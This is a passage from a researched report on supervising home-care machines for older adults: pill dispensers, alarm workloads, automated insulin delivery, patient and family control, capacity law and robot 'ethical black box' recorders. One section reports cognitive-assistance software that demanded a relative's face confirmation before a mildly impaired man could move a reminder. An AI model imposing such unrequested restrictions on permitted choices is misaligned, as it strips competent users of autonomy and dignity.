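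The two figures measure slightly different things, because the machine counted a dose as taken if the patient removed it within two hours, while people in the other group marked their own missed doses on a calendar. The calendar group's adherence rose from 85 per cent in the first week to 93 per cent in the last, perhaps because filling in the calendar made them more attentive. From week 15, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. About a third of each group dropped out.

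In *An In-Home Medication Dispensing System to Support Medication Adherence*, Patel, Ivo and colleagues (2022) gave a dispenser to 58 people in Ontario for six months and also found 98 per cent adherence on average, with individual figures ranging from 76.5 to 100 per cent. They had no comparison group and did not measure adherence beforehand, and two of them were affiliated with companies that supply such systems.

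The effects on health are less clear. Gargioni and colleagues describe a randomised trial of Medido, another commercial dispenser, in people with Parkinson's disease. Physical disability improved among older and more severely affected patients but not significantly among the others, and many measurements were missing.

*Systematic Review of Effects of Medication Dispenser Use by Home-Dwelling Older Adults* (Salmensuu, Hyttinen-Huotari and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies found in searches that ended in April 2022. It found no strong evidence of benefit for any outcome. It found moderate evidence that dispensers improve blood pressure and long-term blood sugar, but it defined "dispenser" broadly, and these two results came from punch cards and compartment boxes. Punch cards don't send alarms, so we can learn little from these results about supervision by exception. The review found no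 studies of how dispensers affect the experiences of care staff, who have to answer the alarms.

Unlike trials with carefully chosen users, a recent Welsh pilot involved adults who already had trouble with their medicines because of sensory loss, cognitive impairment or poor dexterity. The local council offered them dispensers. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital dispensing device pilot helps participants remain in their own homes*, the Welsh government said in January 2026 that four in five participants could use the device successfully. Even by this figure, which comes from the government that paid for the pilot, one in five could not.

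Better data should be available, because Evondos claims in a press release, INS News' *Evondos Group Launches in UK, delivering impressive £1.46m annualised savings in Medway*, to have dispensed more than 100 million doses. An independent study that counted the alarms linked to even a small share of those doses, and measured how long each patient waited for help, would be far more informative than data on 27 patients from 2013 and 2014.

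### How many exceptions a service would have to handle

The old Finnish figures can still illustrate the workload. The service that Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues studied had about 1,500 patients and 800 care staff. It bought only 110 dispensers, but if every patient had one and took medicines 2.9 times a day, the average in the Espoo homes, the machines would make about 4,350 releases a day.

If a nurse had to approve every release, at one minute each, the approvals would take 72.5 hours a day, or about nine eight-hour shifts. Under supervision by exception, about 56 a day would need a person, based on the Espoo rate of 27 exceptions in 2,090 reminders. Roughly 31 would be mechanical faults, which go to technical staff first, and 25 would be uncollected sachets. At ten minutes each, the 56 would take a little over nine hours. If a quarter also required a 40-minute visit, including the drive,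 that would add about nine hours.

This large saving explains why the approach appeals to services that can't recruit enough nurses. However, 56 exceptions a day is probably too low an estimate, because it is based on all 1,500 patients managing as well as 27 selected ones under close supervision. If 2 per cent of doses went uncollected or late, as in the Ontario study, there would be 87 exceptions a day. If instead one patient in five struggled with the machine and missed one dose in ten, while the rest did as well as the patients in Espoo, there would be about 132.

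The alarms would also arrive in clusters. If 40 per cent of the day's doses were due at around 08:00, about 22 of the 56 alarms would come in the same part of the morning. One nurse making ten-minute calls would need more than three and a half hours for them, and a patient on a blood thinner might be last on her list. The service could stagger the dosing times, put more people on the morning shift or rank the alarms by medicine. Some days would also bring far more alarms than the average, such as when a storm cuts the power to 200 homes at once.

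Fewer visits may not mean less work overall. Staff in Päijät-Häme told Melkas and colleagues that their total workload had not fallen, because the number of patients kept growing. The dispensers had replaced the easy visits, so the remaining ones were difficult.

### What automated insulin delivery adds

Some people with diabetes already rely on software that makes harder decisions than any pill dispenser. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program works out how much insulin the person needs and a pump delivers it. A clinician sets up the treatment but doesn't approve each adjustment. If glucose goes too low or too high, the system alerts the wearer, and some sensors can also share readings with a relative's phone. People therefore supervise the software by exception even though it changes the size of a dose, which only Mrs Dahl's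 doctor can do for her.

Trials of automated insulin delivery support letting a device act on its own well. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants in total. People using automated delivery spent 22 percentage points more of their time with normal glucose than people on conventional insulin treatment, or more than five extra hours a day.

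One of the larger individual trials, *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), lasted 13 weeks. The share of time that blood sugar was in the target range rose from 48 to 64 per cent with automated delivery and from 51 to 52 per cent in the control group. One person in the automated group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, which can cause confusion or unconsciousness. Tandem Diabetes Care, which makes insulin pumps, funded the trial.

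Trials with older, sicker participants are the most relevant to home care. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, describes a trial with 26 adults on dialysis, with an average age of 68. Each spent 20 days with a fully automated system and 20 days with conventional treatment. Their glucose was in the target range 53 per cent of the time with the automated system and 38 per cent without it, and they also spent slightly less time with low glucose. One severe low occurred during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running. A single case proves little, but it suggests that a patient may be in most danger when the automation has stopped and nobody has taken over. The protocol *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes a larger trial of the same approach, with 244 adults over 26 weeks.

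These results show that software can safely adjust a risky medicine at home without a clinician approving each dose, at least for selected patients over a few weeks or months, but not that a dispenser could do the same with Mrs Dahl's blood thinner. An insulin system measures the glucose level it controls, gets a new reading within minutes and can reduce the next dose if it has given slightly too much. A dispenser has no comparable reading of how Mrs Dahl's blood is clotting, and it can't take back a tablet she has swallowed.

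The alarms also go to different people. A pump alerts its wearer, who can often treat low blood sugar by eating sugar. The dispenser's alarm goes out when Mrs Dahl has left her sachet in the machine despite its alerts, and the person who receives it may be 50 minutes away by car.

Even with insulin, a system that calls for help based on a sensor reading is only suitable for patients in whom the sensor works. Reznik, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Should people with type 2 diabetes treated by multiple daily insulin injections*, designed a trial that combined automated insulin delivery with home health care for people who could not manage their injections at home on their own. A registry entry on Veeva lists 43 participants and many exclusions. People on dialysis could not join because, according to the sensor's manual, its readings might be inaccurate for them.

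### Trouble that sets off no alarm

Critics object that such a system detects only the exceptions its designers built it to detect. Mrs Dahl's unreported fall in the kitchen would not set off an alarm as long as she kept collecting her sachets.

The Ontario study suggests how much a missed-dose alarm can leave out. Pharmacists spoke with the participants in person, by phone or by video, and identified 117 problems with their medicines. Only 3 of these were failures to take a medicine as prescribed, so an alarm about uncollected doses could have detected 3 at most. In 47 cases the patient needed a medicine she wasn't getting, in 23 the dose was dangerously high and in 19 the medicine was causing an adverse reaction.

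The dispenser may have kept the number of missed doses low, so that comparison could understate its benefit a little. Some of the other problems were also minor, and vitamin D was the medicine most often involved. But a dispenser would have released all 23 dangerously high doses on time.

Silence can also have a technical cause. Patel and colleagues lost data when participants disconnected the device from the internet or removed its batteries. They filled short gaps by repeating the last recorded value, and they acknowledge that this may have made adherence look better than it was. A home care service that treated silence the same way would assume that a patient with a dead dispenser was still taking her tablets. It is safer for each dispenser to send a regular signal and for the central system to raise an alarm when the signal stops.

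Some faults trigger an alarm only after they have affected the patient. In the Espoo homes, a nurse reported that a patient had not taken a medicine because the machine's spoken instructions had stopped. The system raised alarms for undelivered and uncollected sachets but not for a voice failure, so staff could learn of the fault only after the patient had missed the dose.

Supporters of supervision by exception can respond by counting more events as exceptions. The dispenser in the Ontario study can display a pharmacist's questions on its screen. Mrs Dahl's could display questions each evening about whether she had fallen or noticed any bleeding, and alert a nurse if she answered yes. This would catch some of what the present alarms miss, if she remembers the fall and is willing to report it. Each added trigger also produces more false alarms, and people who receive too many tend to become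 less attentive to them.

It would be better to keep some contact that doesn't depend on an alarm. In Kajander-Unkuri and colleagues' study, the average patient went from almost three medication visits per weekday to about one a week. Using part of the saved time for longer visits would restore some of the lost chances to notice a bruise or an empty fridge.

Dispensers should free enough staff time for unhurried visits, at least on paper. IHE (2021), a Swedish health economics institute, calculated that in a hypothetical municipality with 500 patients, giving dispensers to 5 per cent of them would save staff 354 hours a month, or about 14 hours for each of those 25 patients. Using two of the 14 hours for visits would still leave most of the saving. But this is only a calculation, and staff in Päijät-Häme found that new patients took up the time. A manager who wants Mrs Dahl to keep a weekly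 visit would therefore do well to write it into her care plan before the dispenser arrives, while the hours are still in the budget.

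## The case for giving control to the patient and the family

Between the nurse's visits, Mrs Dahl is alone with the machines, and whatever they do affects her body or her home. Supporters of patient control therefore argue that she should be able to refuse a dose, send a robot away or switch off a camera without asking anyone. Many would also give her family some control, since relatives often set up the devices and answer the alarms. The case for patient control is stronger than the case for family control, and the two can conflict.

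### Why the patient should have the controls

An adult who can decide for herself may refuse a tablet from a nurse, even if the nurse thinks she is making a mistake. She keeps that right when a home care service replaces the nurse with a dispenser. The machine can't make her swallow the tablet, but it can repeat a reminder until she gives in, and a robot on wheels can follow her into the bedroom. If she has no way to stop this, her right to refuse gives her little protection.

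Refusing a dose may even be the safest thing a patient can do. If she has a headache after a fall and leaves her evening blood thinner in the machine because she feels unwell, she may be doing what a doctor would have told her to do. But if she leaves it because she is tired of taking tablets, she risks a clot. A nurse can only find out why by asking, so a refusal should lead to a phone call instead of more reminders.

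Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, add an argument from disability studies. Non-disabled people have long made decisions for disabled people, assuming that disabled people don't really know what they want or need. The paper uses the term "robot-mediated paternalism" for cases where a robot plays a part in an act meant to benefit someone who doesn't know the act's aim or doesn't want it. A person can also accept the aim but reject the method. Mrs Dahl might welcome help with eating properly but object to a robot that tells her daughter whenever she skips lunch.

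Some disability writers defend a "dignity of risk". In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite Tanis and Lewis for the view that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and take reasonable risks. Mrs Dahl already accepts a risk by living alone, and few people would take that choice away from her to prevent a fall. In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) argue that designers of assistive technology should consider power explicitly.

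Disabled people have also raised these questions themselves. *Disability Rights and Robotics* (Savage and Curran, 2023) describes a British project in which disabled people and family carers worked as co-researchers with students and academics. Members of a group with experience of disability or family caring worried about who could see their personal data, and said they would prefer a human carer. Young disabled students asked whether a robot would understand somebody who talks through speech software. If it didn't, that person couldn't send it away with a spoken command. Social work students raised the right to refuse a robot.

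The same group enjoyed Double, a screen on wheels that a person steers from elsewhere. They found it more inclusive than a video call because they could control where it went in the room. This was one small project, but it suggests that disabled people may want to operate a robot as well as be able to stop it.

### How much control people say they want

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34, recruited at an American university. Participants watched a 90-second video of Stretch, the wheeled robot with one arm, and read about four versions of it. They answered six questions about each version, including how much control they would have and how responsible they would feel. The table gives the scores estimated from the researchers' statistical model, on a scale from 1 to 5.

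| Version of the robot | Who determines what it does | Predicted sense of control |
|---|---|---|
| Steered by the user | The user, moment by moment | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user | The user, through demonstrations; the robot then works alone | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | The manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| Steered by a hired professional | The professional, from elsewhere | 1.4 |

The taught robot and the fully autonomous one both work alone, but their scores differ by a full point. If patients feel the same way, Mrs Dahl would feel more in control of a companion robot whose reminder times and wording she had chosen herself. The hired operator scored lowest, although the predicted score rises to 2.6 for a user who trusts the operator.

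Participants then ranked the four versions for eight household tasks. The researchers dropped two tasks from the analysis, partly because participants had found them confusing. For watering plants and fetching the mail, most preferred a robot that works alone. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching their own prescribed medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly ranked the robot they steered themselves first and the fully autonomous one last. They also wanted to be more involved in a task when a robot was helping than when a person was.

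The survey participants were young, had little experience of robots and were responding to descriptions. Someone who has just had surgery may be unable to steer a robot arm to the kitchen, and even some of the participants doubted that they could control the robot well. Yang and colleagues call for a larger, more varied sample and for research with physically disabled people.

Another of the tasks shows how "user control" can hide a conflict between patient and family. Participants imagined a robot playing board games with their ill mother while they were out of town, and they most often wanted to steer it themselves. The "user" here is the absent son or daughter. The mother had no say in the choice, and she might not want her child to steer a robot with a camera around her living room.

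### Refusing a dose and changing a dose

In the United States, the FDA advises makers of dispensers to limit patient control, which conflicts with the participants' wish to control medicines. It notes that some medication errors happen because patients cannot properly identify their medicines. If Mrs Dahl could reprogram the dispenser and mistook her blood thinner for a vitamin pill, she might double the dose.

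This is a good reason not to let the patient set the dose, but it isn't a reason to stop her from refusing one. A dispenser of the kind the FDA describes waits for her command, so she can refuse by not giving it. To refuse for a sensible reason, she needs the information on the pharmacist's label, which may include warnings. The FDA recommends that this information remain available to the patient after the package has gone into the machine.

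It is harder to let people switch off a camera safely when the machine relies on it. In *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors*, Basapur, Gellman and colleagues tested a dispenser for people with dementia. It unlocks when it recognises the patient's face, films the patient taking the tablet and can alert carers. All 35 pairs of patients and carers managed to dispense a tablet at least once, but they did so in a Chicago clinic with staff watching, and the patients only pretended to take the vitamin C it released. Several authors also worked for the manufacturer. The test can't show whether people would put up with being filmed taking their tablets at home every day.

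If Mrs Dahl objects to the camera, the service should offer her another way to unlock the machine and another check, such as a phone call. Otherwise, she would have to choose between her privacy and her medicines.

### A household in New Hampshire

*Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*, a June 2026 Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes a couple in Durham, New Hampshire, who use a Stretch robot at home. Brian Marquis, 59, has dementia and a brain injury from a 2012 car crash. His wife Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, could not find enough home care workers and wrote to a robotics professor at the University of New Hampshire. The professor's laboratory now runs the robot as a pilot, funded by the National Institute on Aging.

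The robot comes into the living room several times a day and asks Brian whether he wants to exercise. He answers yes or no, and if he agrees, its screen plays a workout video. It also reminds him to eat lunch, drink water, take his medicines and follow his evening routine, and to wash once he has entered the bathroom. Brian, who could not remember to wash his face, said the robot had almost "set me free". Brenda used to order groceries online because she was afraid to leave him for long. Now she goes out to shop or play mahjong.

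The couple keep the robot's care protocol on the wall. Brenda can read what the robot should do, notice if an item is out of date, and compare the sheet with what she sees when she is at home. When she is out, she cannot learn from the sheet whether Brian said no to the exercise, swallowed his medicine or fell on the way to the kitchen. If the sensors missed him entering the bathroom, the robot would not prompt him to wash, and she would have no reason to suspect it. The story mentions no alerts, log or remote view that would give her this information.

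This arrangement seems reasonable for reminders to drink water or exercise. A missed prompt usually does little harm, and Brenda knows better than the laboratory what her husband can manage alone for an hour. Trusting the robot also frees her afternoons, which is a good reason to have it but also a reason for somebody else to check the arrangement now and then, especially the medicine reminders.

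### When family sign-off takes too much away

Brian wanted the help he got, but many of the people Meng and colleagues studied resented theirs. The study covered 45 people with cognitive impairment (problems with memory or thinking) who used conversational software such as medical question-and-answer assistants, memory-training tools and companion chatbots. None of the systems was a robot. The researchers interviewed 31 people directly and asked a doctor or relative about the other 14. Doctors had assessed the impairment as mild in 22, moderate in 12 and severe in 11.

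When a man of 60 with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, the system required confirmation from his family and would not continue until it recognised a second person's face. Another man, 67, complained that it told him to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. A woman of 66 said the safeguards were the barrier, because they made her take extra steps and involve other people in tasks she could have done alone.

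The doctors and relatives in the study tended to like the same safeguards because they required a named person to take responsibility. Meng and colleagues conclude that such measures can support people with severe impairment but restrict those with mild impairment, who can still make many of the decisions that the system assigns to someone else. The interviews can't show how many bad decisions the safeguards prevented, so it is unclear how much protection would be lost by loosening them, although it is hard to see what danger justified requiring a face scan to move a reminder.

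People with severe impairment made almost no complaints, but the researchers warn against taking this as approval. These people used the software less and expected less of it, and carers often pressed the buttons for them. Some may also have lost the ability to object. One carer said of a woman that she "just does whatever she's told". By contrast, a man with moderate impairment said that the limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him. If a home care service asks only Mrs Dahl's daughter whether the robot is working well, it will learn whether the daughter is satisfied, but not necessarily whether Mrs Dahl is.

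### Confusion that comes and goes

The abilities of people with dementia can vary during the day. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people who care for or work with people with dementia, including four relatives, three professional carers and two dementia nurses. The interviewees described disorientation that returns throughout the day, sometimes within minutes of a successful reminder. Signs include waking at night, waiting for a meal at the wrong time, and growing agitation in the late afternoon and evening. Eleven of the 14 named confusion about time as the most common form.

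Twelve participants were open to a robot that helped in these moments, provided that it supported the person and didn't correct her. Carers sometimes choose not to correct a mistake, because the correction upsets the person and she soon forgets it. A robot that corrected Mrs Dahl every time she got the day wrong would be doing what experienced carers have learned to avoid. Ten participants wanted the robot to involve a carer in some situations, such as when there was a safety risk or the robot could not reliably interpret the situation.

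The researchers did not speak to anyone with dementia, and they acknowledge that people with dementia may have different views from carers. The interviews therefore provide a lot of evidence about when carers want an alert but very little about when Mrs Dahl would want her daughter to get one.

A patient who has an episode of confusion may still be able to make some decisions for herself. For example, she may get the day of the week wrong but still know that she doesn't want a camera in her bedroom.

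### Settling who may change what

Many legal systems deal with this by assessing decision-specific capacity, which is whether a person can make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, others must assume that an adult can decide unless they establish that she can't. They ask whether she can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to choose, weigh it and communicate her choice. An unwise decision isn't enough to show that she lacks capacity. On the same evening, Mrs Dahl might be able to decide whether the robot may talk to her but unable to weigh the risks of stopping her blood thinner.

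Before anyone concludes that a patient can't make a decision, they should give her the help she needs to reach and express one. This is called supported decision-making, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to provide access to such support. The support can be very simple. One professional carer told Akinrintoyo and Salomons that without a clock people don't know the time, but with one "they can work it out themselves".

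For Mrs Dahl, support could mean discussing the camera at ten in the morning, when she is at her best, and showing her the picture her daughter would see. One man in the study by Meng and colleagues felt uneasy when the software notified him that it was recording, because he didn't understand what that meant. Showing him a picture might have helped more than another notice.

Advance instructions cover the times when support isn't enough. While Mrs Dahl can still decide, she writes down what she wants for when she can't, for example that the robot may ring her daughter at night but may not show her daughter the bedroom. The legal force of such a document varies. In England and Wales, a valid advance refusal of a specific treatment binds professionals, but a wish about a camera only guides them. The table shows how the three ideas could divide authority in her case.

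| Decision | If Mrs Dahl can make it at the time | If she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the evening sachet | She decides, and a nurse rings to ask why | The robot applies no pressure; a nurse or doctor decides what to do next |
| Send the companion robot away | She decides | It still leaves the room, and calls somebody if she may be in danger |
| Switch off the bedroom camera | She decides | Her advance instruction applies |
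| Move a reminder about meals or drinks | She decides | Her daughter can move it |
| Choose who gets alerts | She decides | The list she chose earlier stays in place |
| Change a medicine or dose | Her doctor proposes it and she agrees or refuses | Her doctor follows the law on treating people who can't consent |

An advance instruction can still turn out badly. Mrs Dahl may agree in the morning that the robot should sit with her that evening, then be frightened of it at nine. Sending it away does little harm, so her present distress should count for more than her earlier permission. Missing a dose of her blood thinner could do much more harm, so the nurse has to be involved in that case.

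The table also depends on somebody judging whether she can decide. Meng and colleagues suggest that software could adjust its safeguards using signals such as slow replies and expressions of frustration, along with clinicians' formal assessments. That seems fine for shortening a question or offering a break, but it would be dangerous to take controls away from her this way. She might be slow because she is tired, or frustrated because the robot won't leave. If the software detects possible confusion, it should call a person who can talk to her, and she should keep her controls in the meantime.

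### When a relative disagrees or can't be trusted

Ghosh and colleagues imagine María, who has had a stroke and now has trouble with her memory, vision and balance. She lives alone, several hours from her son Matthew, and refuses both a nurse's visits and a move to assisted living. Matthew offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she doesn't want it. They should decide together whether to have the robot and what it should do, the researchers argue, but the paper leaves open what should happen if they can't agree. The researchers accept that good care can sometimes mean overriding a person's decision, as when somebody with dementia is in danger.

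María's memory problems don't settle whether she has the capacity to make this decision. Somebody other than Matthew, such as her doctor, should find out whether she understands that she could have a second stroke and lie undiscovered for a day. If she does, the robot stays out. Matthew can still decide what he will do, and he is entitled to say that he can't be the only person on call. They might then agree on a more limited arrangement, such as a device that contacts him only if she hasn't answered a morning greeting by ten. He would know that she was up, and the rest of her day would stay private.

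Matthew means well, but some relatives don't. A controlling son could use the same camera and alerts to watch who visits his mother, and he could refuse the confirmation she needs to change a setting. A relative who pays for her care, or expects to inherit her savings, might point to the robot as a reason to cancel the nurse. None of the three user studies was designed to examine this kind of abuse, so we can't tell from them how common it would be.

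Some precautions don't depend on knowing which relatives are trustworthy. Paying for the robot shouldn't give anyone authority over the patient. Some participants in the survey by Yang and colleagues said that buying a robot would make them feel responsible for what it did, and a daughter who has spent thousands on one may feel entitled to run it. Legal authority over the patient's money shouldn't be enough either. In England and Wales, a power of attorney for property and finances doesn't cover health and welfare. That requires a separate one, which can be used only when the person lacks capacity for the decision in question.

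Mrs Dahl also needs a way to reach a professional, and no relative should be able to switch it off. If somebody adds a camera, removes a friend from her contacts or locks her out of a setting, the service should tell her and her nurse. The nurse should sometimes ask her about the robot with no relative in the room and the camera off, since a woman who is afraid of her son is unlikely to complain while he is listening. If the nurse suspects abuse, the service can suspend the son's access, but it should first add somebody else to the alarm list, because otherwise the next alarm may go to nobody.

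## The case for recording everything and investigating afterwards

Supporters of full recording accept that live checking at home will always be patchy, whether it depends on a nurse, an alarm or the family. They want each robot to keep a record detailed enough that somebody can later work out what it did and why, so that the manufacturer can correct any fault in every similar machine.

### What home care could copy from aviation

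Supporters of this approach take aviation as their model, where the first national accident investigation agency dates from 1915. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), air accident investigators ask what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They keep this work separate from blame. Nobody may use the information they collect to punish a pilot or sue an airline, so staff have less reason to hide a mistake.

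Airlines also investigate near misses, events that could have hurt somebody but didn't. For example, a badly written maintenance procedure may cause a technical fault that makes a crew abandon a take-off. The airline's safety team can then rewrite the procedure before the same fault hurts anyone. A single airline or hospital may carry out hundreds of these smaller investigations a year, often finishing each one within days or weeks.

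A near miss in Mrs Dahl's home could easily go unnoticed. After a power cut, her dispenser restarts with its clock an hour slow and releases the 20:00 sachet at 21:00. She takes the tablets, comes to no harm and forgets about it. The dispenser logs the release at 20:00, so a nurse who reads the log sees nothing wrong.

Manufacturers can also find faults that are too rare for any nurse to recognise. If a fault occurs once in every 100,000 releases, a patient who takes two doses a day would encounter it about once every 137 years. A manufacturer with 50,000 such patients would have about one case a day, and an engineer comparing the records could spot the pattern within a week. The manufacturer could then send corrected software to every machine, although a bad correction would spread just as fast.

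Full recording also helps with errors that set off no alarm, such as a fall that Mrs Dahl's companion robot fails to detect. Stored images and sound would let an investigator see the fall and find out why the software missed it.

This argument is strongest for machines that many people use. For an experimental robot like the one in New Hampshire, there are few similar machines to learn from.

### From a 2017 proposal to a draft standard

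In 2017 Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist at the University of the West of England, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they considered it unethical to use a robot without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes an ambitious version for robots with an "ethical governor", software that applies ethical rules to the robot's actions. The recorder would store the governor's internal states so that an investigator could find out exactly why the robot made a wrong decision.

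RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project that began in 2019, developed the idea. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents the project's first draft of an open standard, which anyone can use for free. The draft specifies what a recorder stores and in what format. It allows data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't change what the robot does.

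The draft has three types of record. Each includes the date and time from the recorder's own clock, as well as a checksum, a number calculated from the record's contents that helps reveal corrupted data.

| Type of record | Number | Required contents | Optional contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta data | One | Robot's name and manufacturer; a responsible person's contact details; recorder's name and version | Robot's version and serial number; its operator |
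| Data data | One | Number of records stored; where to write the next; dates and times of the oldest and newest | The manufacturer's own fields |
| Robot data | As many as fit | Time on the robot's own clock | Motor commands and actual positions; battery level; sensor readings; images and sound; commands and replies; decisions and reasons; WiFi status; the manufacturer's own fields |

The two clocks would expose the fault in Mrs Dahl's dispenser, because its time and the recorder's would differ by an hour. But a manufacturer could follow the draft without storing anything about what the robot sensed, did or decided. Some of these fields have to be optional, because a talking device may have no wheel movements to record. There seems to be less reason to make the robot's decisions or version number optional. An engineer who finds a fault needs the version number to know which other robots have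 the same fault.

When a robot records a decision, it stores a four-digit code and, if the manufacturer wishes, a reason. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot records code 0020 and "obstacle detected" as it turns left. Each manufacturer or operator chooses what its codes mean. The draft has no field for medicines, so two brands of dispenser could record the same missed dose in different ways. The decision field is meant for recording the robot's next action, so a fall detector that wrongly concluded no one had fallen might leave no entry there.

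The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds or less often, and commands and replies when they occur. A person can fall in less than two seconds, so the record might miss the moment when a robot bumped into Mrs Dahl. Limited storage is a weak reason for recording so little, because one picture every ten seconds, at the draft's example size of about 300 kilobytes, comes to only 2.7 gigabytes a day.

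When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The manufacturer chooses how much memory to provide. An aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of records, which would be too short if a nurse discovered a fault only when she loaded the next roll.

The draft also contains mistakes. In its sample log, a command to halt and a later command to resume have the same timestamp, although seven other records separate them. In a real log, an error like this could leave investigators unsure whether someone stopped the robot before or after it hit a patient.

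In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) called the draft incomplete and promised later versions. According to the Responsible Technology Institute's *The open standard on the ethical black box for robots presented*, the project had already presented the standard to robotics experts and policymakers that February, at a roundtable with a British parliamentary group. There is little public evidence of a later version or of any manufacturer adopting the standard. When members of the team described a newer recorder in November 2024, they still cited the 2022 draft.

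### What the staged accidents showed

The RoboTIPS researchers invented an accident to test the recorder. Rose, an elderly woman, lives alone with a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her on the floor while the robot is wandering about and has not called anyone.

In their 2020 paper, Winfield and colleagues worked through an imaginary investigation of this case. Rose remembers slipping off a chair while reaching for a high cupboard, but nothing afterwards. The robot's log has no entry for the fall, but it records repeated failures to connect to the hub that links the devices in her home, faulty sensor data and spoken requests for help with the connection. A cleaner explains that she regularly wipes the robot with disinfectant, which has probably damaged the sensors.

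The investigators then use why-because analysis, which tests each suspected cause by asking whether the event would still have happened without it. They conclude that the robot didn't cause the fall. They also find that it couldn't have raised the alarm even if it had noticed the fall, because every alert went through the failed hub. They recommend adding a backup mobile connection and reporting connection faults to an engineer instead of Rose. The researchers invented the accident, the testimony and the log, so the example explains the method without testing it.

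*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) adds evidence about witnesses from online interviews with 22 people in November 2020. Each person played a neighbour who finds Rose, looking at drawings while a researcher told the story. All of them tried to get medical help, and most tried to use Rose's robot for this or another task. Seven tried to find out why the robot had lost its connection or to help it reconnect, for instance by looking for a reset button. In a real accident, a neighbour who restarted the robot could erase evidence unless a recorder had stored it separately.

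The researcher then asked the participants what they had seen. Several did not mention that the robot had spoken or moved closer, even when asked about it. The participants were looking at drawings at home, perhaps with distractions, so they may have paid less attention than real witnesses. But they gave their accounts within minutes, while a real investigator might arrive days later.

The researchers first staged the accident with a real robot in April 2022, at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. They used a Pepper, a wheeled humanoid with a touchscreen on its chest. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, had planned to hire an actor to play Rose, an 85-year-old woman, with a healthcare professional as the paramedic and someone from outside robotics as the neighbour. In the pilot, five men from the laboratory played Ross (who replaced Rose), the neighbour,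 the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager of the housing complex. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole story.

Two investigators from Oxford, Lars Kunze and Keri Grieman, inspected the scene and the robot, read the log and interviewed all five men. Winfield reports that they correctly worked out the robot's role, although the testimony was not always reliable. He withheld the details so that new volunteers could repeat the exercise. RoboTIPS (2025) describes the full event in July 2022, in which an expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety also reached the right answer. These short accounts omit what each witness said, what the log added and what remained uncertain, so we can't tell whether the investigators would have succeeded without the recorder.

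A third exercise, in June 2023, concerned a girl who had become too attached to a robotic dog. The researchers simulated only the investigation, to avoid distressing a child. Investigators used the log and the testimony to determine why the toy had misbehaved. The causes in the scenario included a software virus.

The best-documented case is a staged warehouse accident, not one from home care. Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged it in February 2024 with a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things, and describe it in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024). In the scenario, Paul, the wearer, scuffles with his supervisor Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul keeps working alone until a box falls on his face and knocks him out. The recorder stored 12 readings a second.

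| Question | What people in the scenario claimed | What the log contained | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike blamed a deliberate push; Paul denied it | No arm movement by the frame, but no data from its muscle sensors | Unresolved |
| Why did the box fall on Paul? | Paul recalled that the frame had stopped responding; a manager blamed his emotional state | Every reading dropped to zero | The frame lost power (high confidence) |

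A log can help investigators weigh conflicting accounts. In the power failure, it supported Paul's account over his manager's, but a broken recorder could also produce zeros. The paper calls the evidence unambiguous, but it also recommends a regular "heartbeat" entry confirming that the robot is on and working, so that investigators can tell a robot failure from a recorder fault. The missing muscle data came from a real fault on the day, and a recorder in Mrs Dahl's home could fail in the same way.

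The investigators found the data hard to interpret and wished they had an exoskeleton expert on their team. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. In The Next Web (2022), RoboTIPS researchers called the recorder a "built-in witness". Webb, Jirotka and colleagues are more careful in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*. They argue that nobody should treat a robot's record of its own actions as neutral, and that the recorder improves safety only as part of an investigation by people.

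The test of the recorder was not independent, because Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had helped write the 2020 framework, and one of the exoskeleton paper's co-authors played the manufacturer's expert. There was also no comparison team that tried to solve the case from testimony alone.

The investigators also wanted a tool that could plot the data or replay it as an animation. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) and the University of Graz developed something similar for GARMI, a nursing robot. TUM's announcement, *More transparency in the human-robot interaction*, describes a recorder that logs a whole care process, such as a rehabilitation session, and displays it in virtual, anonymised form. This could let a nurse without technical training follow what happened, but an anonymised figure might not show that the patient was wincing or already had a bruise. The announcement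 reports no tests of whether the replay helps find the cause of an accident.

### Who would investigate, and how little is public

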